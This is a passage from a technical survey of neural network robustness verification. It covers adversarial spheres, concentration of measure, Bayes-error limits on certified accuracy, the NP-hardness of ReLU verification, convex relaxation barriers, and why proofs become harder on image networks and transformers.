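Local robustness covers only the neighborhoods of chosen inputs. The method in *Global Robustness Verification Networks* tries to cover the entire input space by working backwards from the output. For a fixed set of active neurons, the network is linear, so the rule "class 1 has the higher score" becomes a set of linear inequalities on the inputs, which describe one region of the input space. Repeating this for every combination of active neurons gives all the regions that belong to a class.

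An ordinary ReLU network has too many combinations for the method. With two layers of 60 neurons, it has 2¹²⁰, a number with 37 digits. The method therefore needs a special network, whose activation function acts on groups of neurons. In each layer, the function sets the first group with only negative inputs to zero, multiplies the first group with only positive inputs by a constant, and leaves the other groups unchanged. Only the positions of these two groups matter, so a layer with 20 groups of three neurons has 421 combinations, and two such layers have 177,241. The special networks were less accurate on MNIST, with standard accuracy of 95.1% to 95.5%, compared with 97.8% to 98.3% for ordinary networks of the same size.

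The method then looks for regions that are suspiciously small and isolated, or that protrude into another class's region. The user chooses the thresholds for "small" and "protruding", so on the two-dimensional dataset a plot of the network's output is a useful check on these regions. Size alone cannot show that a region is a mistake, because the training data include a small patch of the first class as noise.

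The plot also helps to check the method's result, which is not a full proof. The method uses random sampling to estimate how large the regions are and which of them touch, so it could miss a narrow connection. In two dimensions, such an error would be visible in the plot. For the search on MNIST, the developers shrank the digits to 4 by 4 pixels, but even those 16 values are too many to plot.

### A robust boundary that is hard to certify

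*Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) uses two-dimensional data to study the gap between what is robust and what a fast method can certify. One class lies where both coordinates are negative and the other lies everywhere else, so the boundary between them has a right-angled corner at (0, 0). Every data point is at least ε = 0.5 from this boundary in Euclidean distance, so a classifier with this boundary is robust on 100% of the data.

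The certificate uses the network's Lipschitz constant K, the most the margin can change per unit of distance between inputs. If the margin at a point is greater than εK, no change to the input of length ε or less can bring it to zero. Once K is known, checking a point takes one comparison.

A network with two hidden neurons can compute max(x₁, x₂), which has exactly the right boundary and K = 1. At the point (0.4, 0.4), its margin is only 0.4, so the certificate fails at ε = 0.5, even though the classifier is robust there because the nearest point of the boundary, the corner, is about 0.57 away. The certificate fails because the points where the network's margin equals 0.5 form another right angle, while the points at distance 0.5 from the corner form an arc.

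Leino proves that the Lipschitz method can certify every robust point if the margin at every point equals the distance to the boundary, which makes K = 1. But this margin has curved level lines, which a piecewise linear network can only approximate with many short straight pieces. Leino trained networks with 2, 20 and 200 hidden neurons. The one with 20 did better than the hand-built network, but only the one with 200, which is 100 times as many as the boundary requires, reached nearly 100% certified accuracy.

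Loose certificates caused only part of the smaller networks' shortfall. These networks also learned a decision boundary with a blunter corner, which is easier to certify but fits the data less well. Only the hand-built network isolates the effect of loose certificates, because its boundary is known to be ideal.

The problem grows with dimension. Suppose d perpendicular faces meet at a corner, and consider the cube of side ε opposite it. The certificate fails throughout the cube, although every point more than ε from the corner is robust. By Leino's formula, the share of the cube that is robust but uncertified is 21% for d = 2, 48% for d = 3 and 99.8% for d = 10. Some of these points are √d times as far from the boundary as robustness requires. Leino cautions that extrapolating from the toy example to real problems is difficult. The example does not show how many sharp corners an image network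 has near its data, or how many faces meet at each.

The example also depends on Euclidean distance. If each coordinate may change independently by up to 0.5, (0.4, 0.4) can move to (−0.1, −0.1) and is not robust. In the max-norm, the distance from the boundary is exactly |max(x₁, x₂)|, so the two-neuron network certifies every robust point. This obstacle therefore matters for Euclidean certificates but not for the per-pixel bounds used in most verification benchmarks.

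### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Two-dimensional data cannot show what happens when inputs have many dimensions. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) drew points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radius 1 for one class and 1.3 for the other, so a perfect classifier could tolerate any change shorter than 0.15. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

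They then attacked it with PGD, scaling the point back to its original radius after each step. This kept every candidate on its own sphere, so its true label was known. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The effect depended on the dimension. In 100 dimensions, the average distance to an error was about 0.7. In fewer than 100, the attack found no errors, though some may exist.

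Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network that allows an exact check. Its hidden layer squares its inputs, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where z is a rotated copy of the input. If some αᵢ is greater than 1, the ellipsoid cuts into the inner sphere along that axis. If some αᵢ is less than 1/1.3², or about 0.59, it extends beyond the outer sphere. The network is correct on every point of both spheres exactly when all 500 coefficients lie between these values, so verifying it means looking at 500 numbers.

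All the coefficients were in range after training on 50 million points, but at least 325 were out of range after training on one million. Even so, another test on 20 million points again found no errors. Coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out on a typical input, so the estimated error rate was below one in ten billion. Even a network that started with correct coefficients acquired adversarial examples within 1,000 further training steps. Its average loss fell meanwhile, because the loss decreases as the network becomes more confident on typical points and doesn't measure how it performs on the worst ones.

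A classifier can be robust on the spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes one based on distances between data points. In high dimensions, two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart. Linking points that are closer than a threshold slightly above √2 therefore connects the points of the inner sphere to one another and leaves those of the outer sphere isolated. Small changes to a point do not alter this pattern, and the resulting classifier makes almost no errors, with or without an attack.

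### Why a few errors can be close to everything

Gilmer and colleagues explain their result by concentration of measure, the tendency of nearly all the probability in a high-dimensional distribution to lie close to any set that is not extremely small. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, a single coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of 1/√n, or 0.045 for n = 500. Nearly all of the surface therefore lies close to the equator, for any choice of north pole.

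Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of the inner sphere, and all the errors form a cap around the north pole. To contain 1% of the surface, the cap must reach down to 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, a height of about 0.10. A typical point is near the equator, so it is only about 0.10 from an error. A cap is also the best case. An isoperimetric inequality, which compares sets of equal size by how much lies near them, shows that errors in any other arrangement are at least as close on average. For an error rate μ on the sphere, the largest possible average distance is approximately

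Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. Doubling the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 would require cutting the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 600,000.

The formula applies to any network. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters, and found that the distance to the nearest error was always close to this maximum. On this dataset, that distance can increase substantially only if the network makes far fewer errors. Because the optimum is known, others have used the spheres to judge their guarantees. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) calculates how far the perturbations covered by its method fall short of that optimum.

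The argument applies only to classifiers that make errors. It also relies on Euclidean distance and, above all, on data that vary equally in every direction. Other proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable replace the sphere with a more general condition, for example that the data are nowhere much denser than a uniform distribution. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, object that these proofs did not include experiments showing that real datasets meet such conditions.

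Gilmer and colleagues found that MNIST, unlike the sphere, has most of its variation in about 100 of the 784 possible directions. They imagined a classifier whose errors all lie at the far end of the direction with the most variation. It would mislabel 1% of the test images, yet the average distance from an image to the nearest error would be 6.59. No theorem can therefore show that a 1% error rate on MNIST forces this average below 6.59.

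Real networks fell short of this figure by very different amounts. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had an estimated average distance of 1.3, while a network trained on adversarial examples had an error rate of 1.4% but an estimated average distance of 5.0. On the spheres, by contrast, a higher error rate always meant that the errors were closer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise judges that the sphere bound alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples, since real data may have much more structure.

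### Estimating the limit on generated images

Zhang and colleagues tried to calculate how robust any classifier could be on realistic images. The calculation requires knowing the distribution of the images, which is unknown for real photographs, so they used image generators. Each generator turns about 100 normally distributed random numbers into an image of a chosen class. One produced MNIST digits, and the other produced pictures from ten ImageNet classes, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, which they called ImageNet10.

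Suppose a classifier mislabels a share α of the generated images. The lists of random numbers behind these errors form a set with probability α. By the isoperimetric inequality for the normal distribution, the lists within a distance r of that set have a total probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + r). Suppose also that moving the list by one unit changes the image by at most L. Lists within ε/L of each other then produce images within ε of each other, so an error lies within ε of at least a share

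Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/L)

of the images. With α = 5% and ε/L = 1, this share is 26%, and robust accuracy cannot exceed 74%.

The estimated values of L were large, which makes the limit mild. For the digit 4, L was about 10, so even a change of length 3 in the image corresponds to a movement of only 0.3 in the list. An error rate of 1.5% then rises to about 3%. Zhang and colleagues also trained classifiers on the generated images and attacked them with PGD:

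| Dataset | ε (Euclidean) | Estimated limit on robust accuracy | Best trained network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated MNIST | 1 | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Generated MNIST | 2 | 97.8% | 83.5% |
| Generated MNIST | 3 | 97.2% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet10 | 1 | 83.5% | 68.5% |
| ImageNet10 | 2 | 81.8% | 49.1% |
| ImageNet10 | 3 | 80.0% | 27.8% |

A network from a certified training method did worse on the digits, scoring 51.1% under attack at ε = 2. The method also did not scale to ImageNet10.

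Concentration of measure thus accounts for little of the vulnerability at ε = 3. The best achievable robustness on ImageNet10 may still be below 80%, because that figure is only an upper limit. To test whether the limit was too high, Zhang and colleagues restricted the attack to images that the generator can produce. The trained networks were far more robust against this attack, and on ImageNet10 they came close to the limit. Most of the images that fooled the networks were therefore ones the generator cannot produce. This suggests that a classifier that labelled all images outside the generator's range correctly would be nearly as robust as the limit allows, although nobody knows how to train one. The experiment does not prove this, because the restricted attack can miss errors.

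The limit depends on the generator. When Zhang and colleagues trained one generator for all ten digits, its estimated L was 27. With this value, an earlier formula by Fawzi and colleagues gives an uninformative limit of over 100% for any ε below 3. Zhang and colleagues estimated L from sampled pairs of points, which tends to underestimate it. A higher L would raise the limits in the table and widen the gap.

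### A ceiling from overlapping classes

Robust accuracy can also have a ceiling because the classes overlap. If the same input can belong to two classes, every classifier must sometimes be wrong. The lowest achievable error rate is the Bayes error. *BOLT* (2025) gives the formula for classes with frequencies πᵢ and densities pᵢ:

Bayes error = 1 − ∫ maxᵢ πᵢpᵢ(x) dx.

This can be computed when the densities are known. Otherwise it has to be estimated from data.

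Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, extend the idea to robustness. Requiring robustness at ε amounts to assigning each input's label to every point within ε of it. This blurs the class densities, and they prove that blurring cannot reduce the Bayes error. Their upper bound on certified accuracy excludes inputs that are on the wrong side of the best boundary for the blurred classes or too close to it.

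One study applied the same certified training method to two synthetic datasets and two image datasets. On Moons, a synthetic dataset of two interlocking crescents with known densities, standard training reached 91.23% accuracy, and the maximum possible is 91.46%. Certified training reached a certified accuracy of 84.24% at ε = 0.15, where the maximum possible is 85.72%. Nearly all of the gap between this certified accuracy and 100% is therefore due to the data, which can be concluded only because the densities are known.

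On Chan, another two-dimensional dataset, the same method reached a certified accuracy of only 32.35% at ε = 0.15. On CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 input dimensions, it reached 60.12% at ε = 2/255. The networks also differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it shows that having few input dimensions does not guarantee high certified accuracy. The density of the Chan classes changes sharply over short distances, and an ε of 0.15 blurs these details enough to change which class is more likely in the centre of the plane.

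Zhang and Sun put the ceiling for CIFAR-10 at 67.49%. This figure needs more caution than the one for Moons because they had to estimate the densities. They used kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on every data point and adds the bumps up, and the width of the bumps can determine the result. For example, if two classes each consist of a single point, at 0 and at 1 on a line, a classifier with its boundary at 0.5 is perfectly robust at ε = 0.2. But the estimated Bayes error rises from practically zero with normal bumps of standard deviation 0.1 to 2.3% with 0.25 and 16% with 0.5.

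Researchers dispute whether CIFAR-10 classes overlap. Leino cites earlier work which found that the classes in standard image datasets are far enough apart for perfect robust accuracy at the usual values of ε. Zhang and Sun reply that taking and compressing a photograph destroys information, and that human annotators disagreed about more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images in one relabelling study. But this disagreement supports only a small loss of achievable accuracy. Zhang and Sun's own estimates of the Bayes error for the two image datasets, before blurring, are between 3.1% and 5.2%. The rest of the loss comes from the blurred densities, and so from the density model.

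Newer results may exceed the 67.49% ceiling. Ladner and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 66.04% for their narrower CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255. If that network is robust on just 146 of the images that timed out, its robust accuracy is above 67.49%.

Changing the definition of robustness has an even larger effect. When Zhang and Sun required the network to match the true label of every neighbouring input, not just the label of the original one, the share on Moons fell from 84.24% to practically zero, but on CIFAR-10 only from 60.12% to 54.26%. The drop is larger on Moons because a known density can supply any number of labelled neighbours, including some with the other label, whereas an image dataset contains few. It does not mean that Moons is the harder problem.

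Related bounds depend on the distribution in the same way, including some described in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) that use the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far one class distribution must move to become the other. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) shows that requiring a network to be right on only most of the perturbation set loosens the limit that overlap places on accuracy but does not remove it. The bound then corresponds to a much smaller ε.

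### Geometry and dimension

A test on random inputs is a poor measure of the distance to the nearest error, and this is the finding from the spheres that transfers best. It requires only that a network have many input dimensions and make some very rare mistakes, and the ordinary MNIST network also combines high accuracy with nearby errors. The stronger claim, that a small error rate makes nearby errors unavoidable, depends on the data varying equally in all directions, and the MNIST calculation is good evidence that it does not hold for images.

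Leino's corner is also geometric and should affect Euclidean certificates for any piecewise linear network, but the size of its effect on image networks is unknown. Leino notes that certified accuracy on images is usually lower than accuracy under attack. The corner would produce this gap, but so would an overestimate of K or an attack that misses errors.

The relation between ε and the distance between classes matters in any number of dimensions but is much easier to measure in two. A few thousand points can cover a region of the plane well enough to estimate its densities, while 50,000 training images leave a 3,072-dimensional space almost empty. The number of dimensions also makes it impossible to check a search through all the regions of an image network against a picture.

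## Why proofs become harder on image networks

Several unrelated obstacles slow proofs about image networks, and most of them also occur, in milder form, on non-image networks. Separating them requires knowing how each one works and, where possible, finding an experiment that changes only one factor.

### Worst-case hardness

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The verification question is whether some input within given linear limits produces an output within other linear limits. For local robustness, a "yes" means that a counterexample exists. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning a time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete questions are the hardest in this class, because a polynomial-time method for any one of them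 would give such a method for all of NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

The proof turns logical formulas into networks. It starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The network computes "not x" as 1 − x, and a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ as

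1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

The output for each clause is 0 if all three terms are false and exactly 1 otherwise, because the ReLU keeps the value from rising above 1 when several terms are true. The outputs for n clauses add up to n only when every clause holds. A fast verifier would therefore also be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

This argument assumes that inputs are 0 or 1, but a network's inputs can take any value in between. Katz and colleagues tried to force each input close to 0 or 1 by requiring ReLU(δ − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + δ) to lie between 0 and δ, for a small δ. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, show that every x from 0 to 1 meets this condition. At x = 0.5, for instance, the sum is 0. Their replacement,

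ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, which repairs the proof. They also fix the argument that the problem belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues offered the counterexample itself as evidence, without showing that its numbers have a reasonable length. Sälzer and Lange use the list of active and inactive neurons instead, since a linear program can then check whether a matching input exists.

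The hardness result holds even for networks with one hidden layer, and it covers local robustness on an ordinary box. For a formula with k variables, Sälzer and Lange build a network whose output, for inputs between 0 and 1, reaches k/2 only when the inputs satisfy the formula. A classifier whose margin is k/2 minus this output is locally robust within ε = 0.5 of the point with all values 0.5 exactly when the formula has no solution.

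The theorem concerns the hardest problems of each size, so a verifier may still solve typical ones quickly. It applies to both toy and image networks, so it cannot explain why image networks are harder to verify. Current verifiers solve the SAT ReLU tasks, although each encodes a logical formula in a network. When Katz and colleagues verified the ACAS Xu networks, the deepest chain of nested splits was always much shorter than 300, the number of ReLUs. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), exact methods had by then scaled to networks with about 100,000 ReLUs.

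Sälzer and Lange also show that if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, verification time grows only polynomially with the rest of the problem, including the number of inputs. Moving from toy data to images adds pixels, which does not by itself cause exponential growth but can make more of the existing neurons unstable.

### Many pixels changing at once

Suppose a neuron in the first layer has d inputs and all its weights have size 1/√d, so the weight vector has Euclidean length 1 for every d. A max-norm perturbation can move each input by ε in whichever direction raises the neuron's weighted sum. The d contributions then add up to d · ε/√d = ε√d. If each input instead moves up or down by ε at random, most contributions cancel and the typical shift is ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so the worst perturbation shifts the weighted sum about 55 times as far as a typical random one.

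Suppose also that the input values vary independently from image to image, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.25, and that the neuron's bias centres its input on zero. The neuron's input then also has a standard deviation of 0.25, and the neuron is unstable whenever the largest possible shift is greater than this input's distance from zero.

| Data | Inputs | Largest shift | Shift at ε = 2/255 | How often the neuron is unstable |
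|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in the plane | 2 | 1.4ε | 0.01 | 4% |
| MNIST | 784 | 28ε | 0.22 | 62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55ε | 0.43 | 92% |
| TinyImageNet | 12,288 | 111ε | 0.87 | over 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 388ε | 3.04 | practically always |

Trained networks depart considerably from these illustrative figures. The exact shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is much smaller than ε√d if a few weights dominate. Convolutional networks also limit the shift because each first-layer neuron sees only a small patch of the image. With a 4 by 4 filter on a colour image, a neuron has only 48 inputs, so its largest shift is about 7ε on both a thumbnail and a full-size photograph. Neurons in later layers depend on larger parts of the image, so the number of pixels matters again for them.

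Pixels in real images are also far from independent. In the extreme case where all pixels brighten and darken together, a neuron with equal positive weights has an input with standard deviation 0.25√d. The largest shift also grows with √d, so at ε = 2/255 the neuron is unstable on only 2.5% of images, whatever their size. A neuron that responds to differences between neighbouring pixels does not have this larger spread, because such differences are usually small. Real first-layer neurons fall between these cases, depending on what they respond to.

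The same factor of √d appears when a certificate for Euclidean distance has to cover a max-norm box, because a corner of the box is ε√d from its centre. In *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020) studied how much of this factor is necessary for real images. They used certificates based on random noise, which others had proved cannot avoid the factor in the worst case. CIFAR-10 images are not the worst case, because Awasthi and colleagues could reconstruct each colour channel, which has 1,024 values, with little error from 200 directions.

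If the network uses only r such directions out of n, the loss factor lies between √r and √n, which is between 14 and 32 for one CIFAR-10 channel. The factor reaches √r only if the directions are concentrated on few pixels. Even a single direction that covers all pixels equally, such as overall brightness, raises the factor to √n. The low-dimensional structure of images therefore helps, but how much depends on which directions the network uses.

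### How loose bounds make more neurons unstable

A verifier has to treat a neuron as unstable if its computed range includes zero, even if the neuron's real input never changes sign. For example, the margin of the small network from the explanation of bounding methods was 2.5 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), with a true range of 0.5 to 2.5. If this margin were the input to a third ReLU in a deeper network, that neuron would always be active and should need no relaxation. However, CROWN gives a range of [−0.5, 2.5] and interval bounds give [−1.5, 2.5], so both methods count the neuron as unstable. Its relaxation then allows an output up to 0.42 too high with CROWN's range and up to 0.94 too high with the interval range. These errors widen the ranges in the next layer, where more neurons may become unstable.

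With interval bounds, this error can grow quickly with depth. In a layer with 100 inputs and weights of ±0.1, every half-width becomes 100 × 0.1 = 10 times as large. A ReLU whose input range is centred on zero then cuts the half-width in half, so the intervals grow fivefold per layer, or 125-fold over three layers. A real perturbation seldom grows this much. CROWN's backward bounds preserve some of the dependence between neurons, so their error grows more slowly, but it still tends to accumulate.

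In branch and bound, each additional unstable neuron can double the number of cases, so 30 unstable neurons can produce about a billion. Checking them all would take about three months at seven milliseconds per case, the speed of α-CROWN on a wide CIFAR-10 network. Ten more unstable neurons would multiply that time by 1,024. Actual runs finish much sooner because verifiers can prove many cases before splitting every unstable neuron. *Learning to Split* (2025) describes another way to reduce the number of cases. After a split, the verifier recomputes the ranges of the other neurons, and any that become stable in that case don't need to be split. Both reductions depend on tight bounds, because loose bounds leave more neurons to split and make each case take longer to prove.

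*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* shows what happens when the network stays the same and only the set of inputs to be covered grows. Its method, BaVerLy, tries to verify several images of one class with a single proof. When the images' perturbation sets were merged at the input layer, the analysis took long and failed to prove most of the images robust, even when they looked alike. The two closest MNIST test images differ by 0.33 in max-norm, so a set that covers both is far larger than a usual perturbation set. Merging the images at a hidden layer, where their values are more similar, worked much better. Verification with hidden-layer merging took 5 hours on average, compared with 13 hours for verifying the images one by one. The number of pixels was the same for input-layer and hidden-layer merging, so hidden-layer merging did better because its merged sets contained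 less unnecessary space.

### The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

One remedy for loose bounds is to compute tighter ones. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured how much tighter the bounds can get with methods that relax each neuron separately. They proved that a family of these methods, including CROWN and several that solve the problem in its dual form, cannot give a better bound than an LP over the triangle relaxations. Tuning the slopes, as α-CROWN does, can approach this limit but cannot pass it.

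They then computed the limit itself. For each image, they solved LPs for the lower and upper bound of every hidden neuron, layer by layer, and used the resulting ranges in a final LP for each rival class. They estimate that a network with 10,000 neurons needs about 100,000 LPs for ten images. At ten seconds per LP, one machine would take 11 days. The experiments ran on 1,000 machines and used more than 22 years of processor time.

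The table gives their MNIST results for a small network design with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The exact method is a mixed-integer solver with a one-hour limit. The fast method uses linear bounds similar to CROWN's. All figures are accuracies, given as shares of the test images and converted from error rates.

| Training | ε | Accuracy under attack | Certified, exact method | Certified, best LP | Certified, fast method | Unanswered by exact method |
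|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 89.9% | 86.5% | 73.6% | 64.9% | 3.3% |
| Normal | 0.03 | 79.6% | 51.3% | 34.3% | 24.2% | 28.2% |
| Normal | 0.05 | 46.6% | 6.0% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 40.7% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 84.1% | 65.6% | 38.4% | 28.7% | 18.1% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 86.6% | 85.6% | 82.8% | 81.7% | 0% |

On the adversarially trained network, the fast method certifies 28.7% of the images. The best LP certifies 38.4%, about ten percentage points more, but requires far more computation. The exact method proves that at least 65.6% are robust, so more than 27% of the images are robust but not certified by the best LP. A better LP solver could not certify these images, because the LP was already solved to its optimum.

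Salman and colleagues attribute the remaining error partly to the boxes around each layer, which treat the ranges of its neurons as independent. A relaxation can avoid some of this loss while still handling one neuron at a time. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) does so by relating a neuron's output to its separate inputs and not just to their weighted sum. In the small example, the first neuron computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). The triangle gives h₁ ≤ 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2. On the square, however, the inequality h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ also holds, and it is tighter wherever x₂ is less than x₁. If the neuron is active, its output is x₁ + x₂, which is at most 1 + x₂, and if it is inactive, its output is 0, which is also at most 1 + x₂. For the same reason, h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding the two gives

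h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2,

and the lower bound on the margin is 0.5, its true minimum. The triangles gave −0.5.

Neurons with many inputs have very many of these inequalities, so the method has to search for useful ones. In tests on standard benchmark networks, its fast version still did better than the best possible method limited to triangles. PRIMA and the cutting planes in α,β-CROWN get past the barrier by constraining several neurons together, while branch and bound does so by removing the relaxation error one neuron at a time. The barrier therefore limits only one way of computing bounds. The alternatives need more computation per bound, and the number of neurons they have to handle grows with the network.

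### Time, memory and the number of classes

Even before any splitting, computing a single set of bounds takes much longer on a large network. *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhong, Ta and colleagues, 2021) examines DeepPoly, a method closely related to CROWN. For n layers with at most N neurons each, DeepPoly's running time grows polynomially, on the order of n²N³, because every layer starts its own pass back to the input. Doubling the depth multiplies this by four, and doubling the width multiplies it by eight. On an ordinary processor, DeepPoly needed about 40 hours for one image on ResNet18, an image network with 18 layers.

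Zhong and colleagues shorten the backward passes by summarising blocks of several layers and jumping across them. Their tool handled image networks with up to a million neurons in about an hour or less per image. The summaries lose some precision, and in a small worked example they raise the upper bound on an output from 5.5 to 6. GPUs also reduce the running time, but they have limited memory. If a verifier stores a linear function of the inputs for every neuron in a layer, a layer of 100 neurons on MNIST needs 78,400 coefficients, or about a third of a megabyte. A layer of 100,000 neurons on a 224 by 224 colour image needs 15 billion coefficients, or about 60 gigabytes. The largest GPU available in VNN-COMP 2026 had 24 gigabytes of memory. A verifier can process such a layer in portions or exploit the structure of convolutions, but the layer still leaves less memory free, so the verifier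 can bound fewer cases at once.

The number of classes adds to the work more predictably. The verifier must bound one margin for each incorrect class: 9 on MNIST or CIFAR-10, 99 on CIFAR-100, 199 on TinyImageNet and 999 on ImageNet. It can use the same hidden-neuron ranges for every margin. A fast bound may also be enough to rule out the classes with very low scores, leaving only a few for branch and bound. But with more classes, it is more likely that one of them scores close to the true class.

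### Products and softmax in transformers

The hardness proof, the triangle and the usual splitting rules all rely on ReLU networks being piecewise linear. Transformers, which many current image classifiers use, are not piecewise linear. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch by lists of numbers. Its attention layers score every pair of patches by multiplying two such lists entry by entry and adding the products. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer uses them to average a third set of lists.

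An ordinary layer multiplies uncertain values by constants, but attention multiplies pairs of values that both depend on the image, so both are uncertain. Suppose x and y can each be anywhere from −1 to 1. At x = y = 0, the true product xy is 0, but its best convex relaxation allows any value from −1 to 1. If an attention score adds 64 such products, it could be anywhere from −64 to 64 under the relaxation when every x and y is 0. The real ranges are usually narrower, but every product adds its own error.

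Splitting also helps less than it does for a ReLU, where one split removes the relaxation error completely. If the verifier splits the range of x at zero, the largest error in the product falls from 1 to 0.5, and another split reduces it to 0.25, but it never reaches zero. Branch and bound can still succeed if the remaining error is small enough relative to the margin, but no finite number of splits makes the network linear on every piece.

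Softmax adds another source of error, because each weight depends on all the scores. The weight for score s₁ is its exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials of all scores. With two scores between −1 and 1, the true weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. A verifier that bounds the numerator and denominator separately gets a range of 0.07 to 3.69, although no weight can exceed 1. Rewriting the weight as 1/(1 + exp(s₂ − s₁)) gives the correct range. Even then, a verifier that treats the two weights as independent allows both to be 0.88 at once, which gives a sum of 1.76, although the weights must sum to 1.

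The number of attention scores grows quickly with image size. A 224 by 224 image in patches of 16 by 16 pixels has 196 patches, and so 38,416 scores for each set of attention weights. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can compute bounds for transformers and branch on nonlinear functions other than ReLU. VNN-COMP has also included a vision transformer benchmark. But a verifier that supports these operations may still compute bounds too loose for a proof.

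### Experiments that change one factor

The effect of ε is the easiest to isolate, because changing it requires no new network. Katz and colleagues tested five points on one ACAS Xu network, with five values of ε at each. These were the times in seconds for two points where every attempt ended in a proof:

| ε | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point 3 | 1 | 53 | 99 | 436 | 863 |
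| Point 5 | 6 | 221 | 1,331 | 4,344 | 14,560 |

At point 5, a tenfold increase in ε made the proof about 2,400 times slower, and the longest run took four hours. These tests varied only five inputs and involved no images. At another point, proofs took 57 and 609 seconds for the two smallest values of ε, while the solver found counterexamples for the three larger values in 24 to 239 seconds. The hardest ε to check can therefore be just below the value at which robustness fails. Modern verifiers are much faster than this one from 2017, so the relative times matter more than the absolute ones.

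Salman and colleagues' results for the normally trained MNIST network show the same effect over a whole test set. When ε increased from 0.02 to 0.05, the share of images that the exact method left undecided rose from 3.3% to 40.7%, although the images and the network, with its 200 hidden neurons, stayed the same.

Training can matter just as much. The last two rows of Salman and colleagues' table compare two differently trained networks with the same design, data and ε. Their standard accuracy is similar, at 96.7% and 95.9%, as is their accuracy under attack. But the exact method left 18.1% of the images undecided on the adversarially trained network, and none on the network whose training included worst-case bounds. The fast method certified 28.7% of the images on the first network and 81.7% on the second.

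Training a network for one type of bound may not make it easier to verify with another. *Cascading Robustness Verification* reports on an MNIST network trained with semidefinite bounds. A fast LP-based method certified 14% of the images, and a semidefinite verifier different from the one used in training certified 22%, although up to 48% could have been robust. A network can therefore seem hard to verify partly because the verifier does not match the training method.

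ReLU-splitting isolates the proof even more cleanly, because it leaves the network's function unchanged. A benchmark called Relusplitter in VNN-COMP 2026 takes an existing network and rewrites it so that stable neurons become unstable. Suppose a neuron's input z always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is active, so its output is simply z. The same value can be computed as

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z).

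Both new neurons are unstable because z − 2 and 2 − z range from −1 to 1. Each introduces a relaxation error of up to 0.5 and is a candidate for splitting. The rewritten network gives the same output as the original for every input, so it is equally robust. Any extra difficulty in verifying it comes from how the network represents its function, not from the dataset.

There is less evidence on whether the images themselves make proofs harder. Salman and colleagues compared the largest ε they could certify with the smallest ε at which PGD found an adversarial example. The PGD value was 1.5 to 5 times the certified value on MNIST for networks with normal or adversarial training, and 1.5 to 2 times on CIFAR-10 for all networks tested. The relative gap was therefore no wider on photographs than on digits, although the comparison covers only ten images from each dataset and the networks differ.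 The researchers found similar gaps on untrained networks with random weights.

These experiments suggest that ε, training and the way a network represents its function explain much of the difficulty, and that photographs add to it mainly because they require larger networks. A classifier for photographs has many inputs and usually needs more neurons and layers than one for two circles. How much this adds is unclear, because none of the experiments replaces photographs with synthetic data of the same dimension while keeping the network design, the training method and ε fixed. Such a test would also need to match the distance between the classes.

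## Training image networks so that they can be verified

In Salman and colleagues' experiments, the training method largely determined how much of an MNIST network's robustness a verifier could prove. Certified training uses this effect by computing worst-case bounds during training and changing the weights to improve them, so that the network is easier to verify afterwards.

### From a bound to a loss

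Training changes a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the true class scores poorly against the others. Image classifiers usually use cross-entropy. If mⱼ is the margin over wrong class j, the cross-entropy loss for one image is

L = ln(1 + Σⱼ exp(−mⱼ)).

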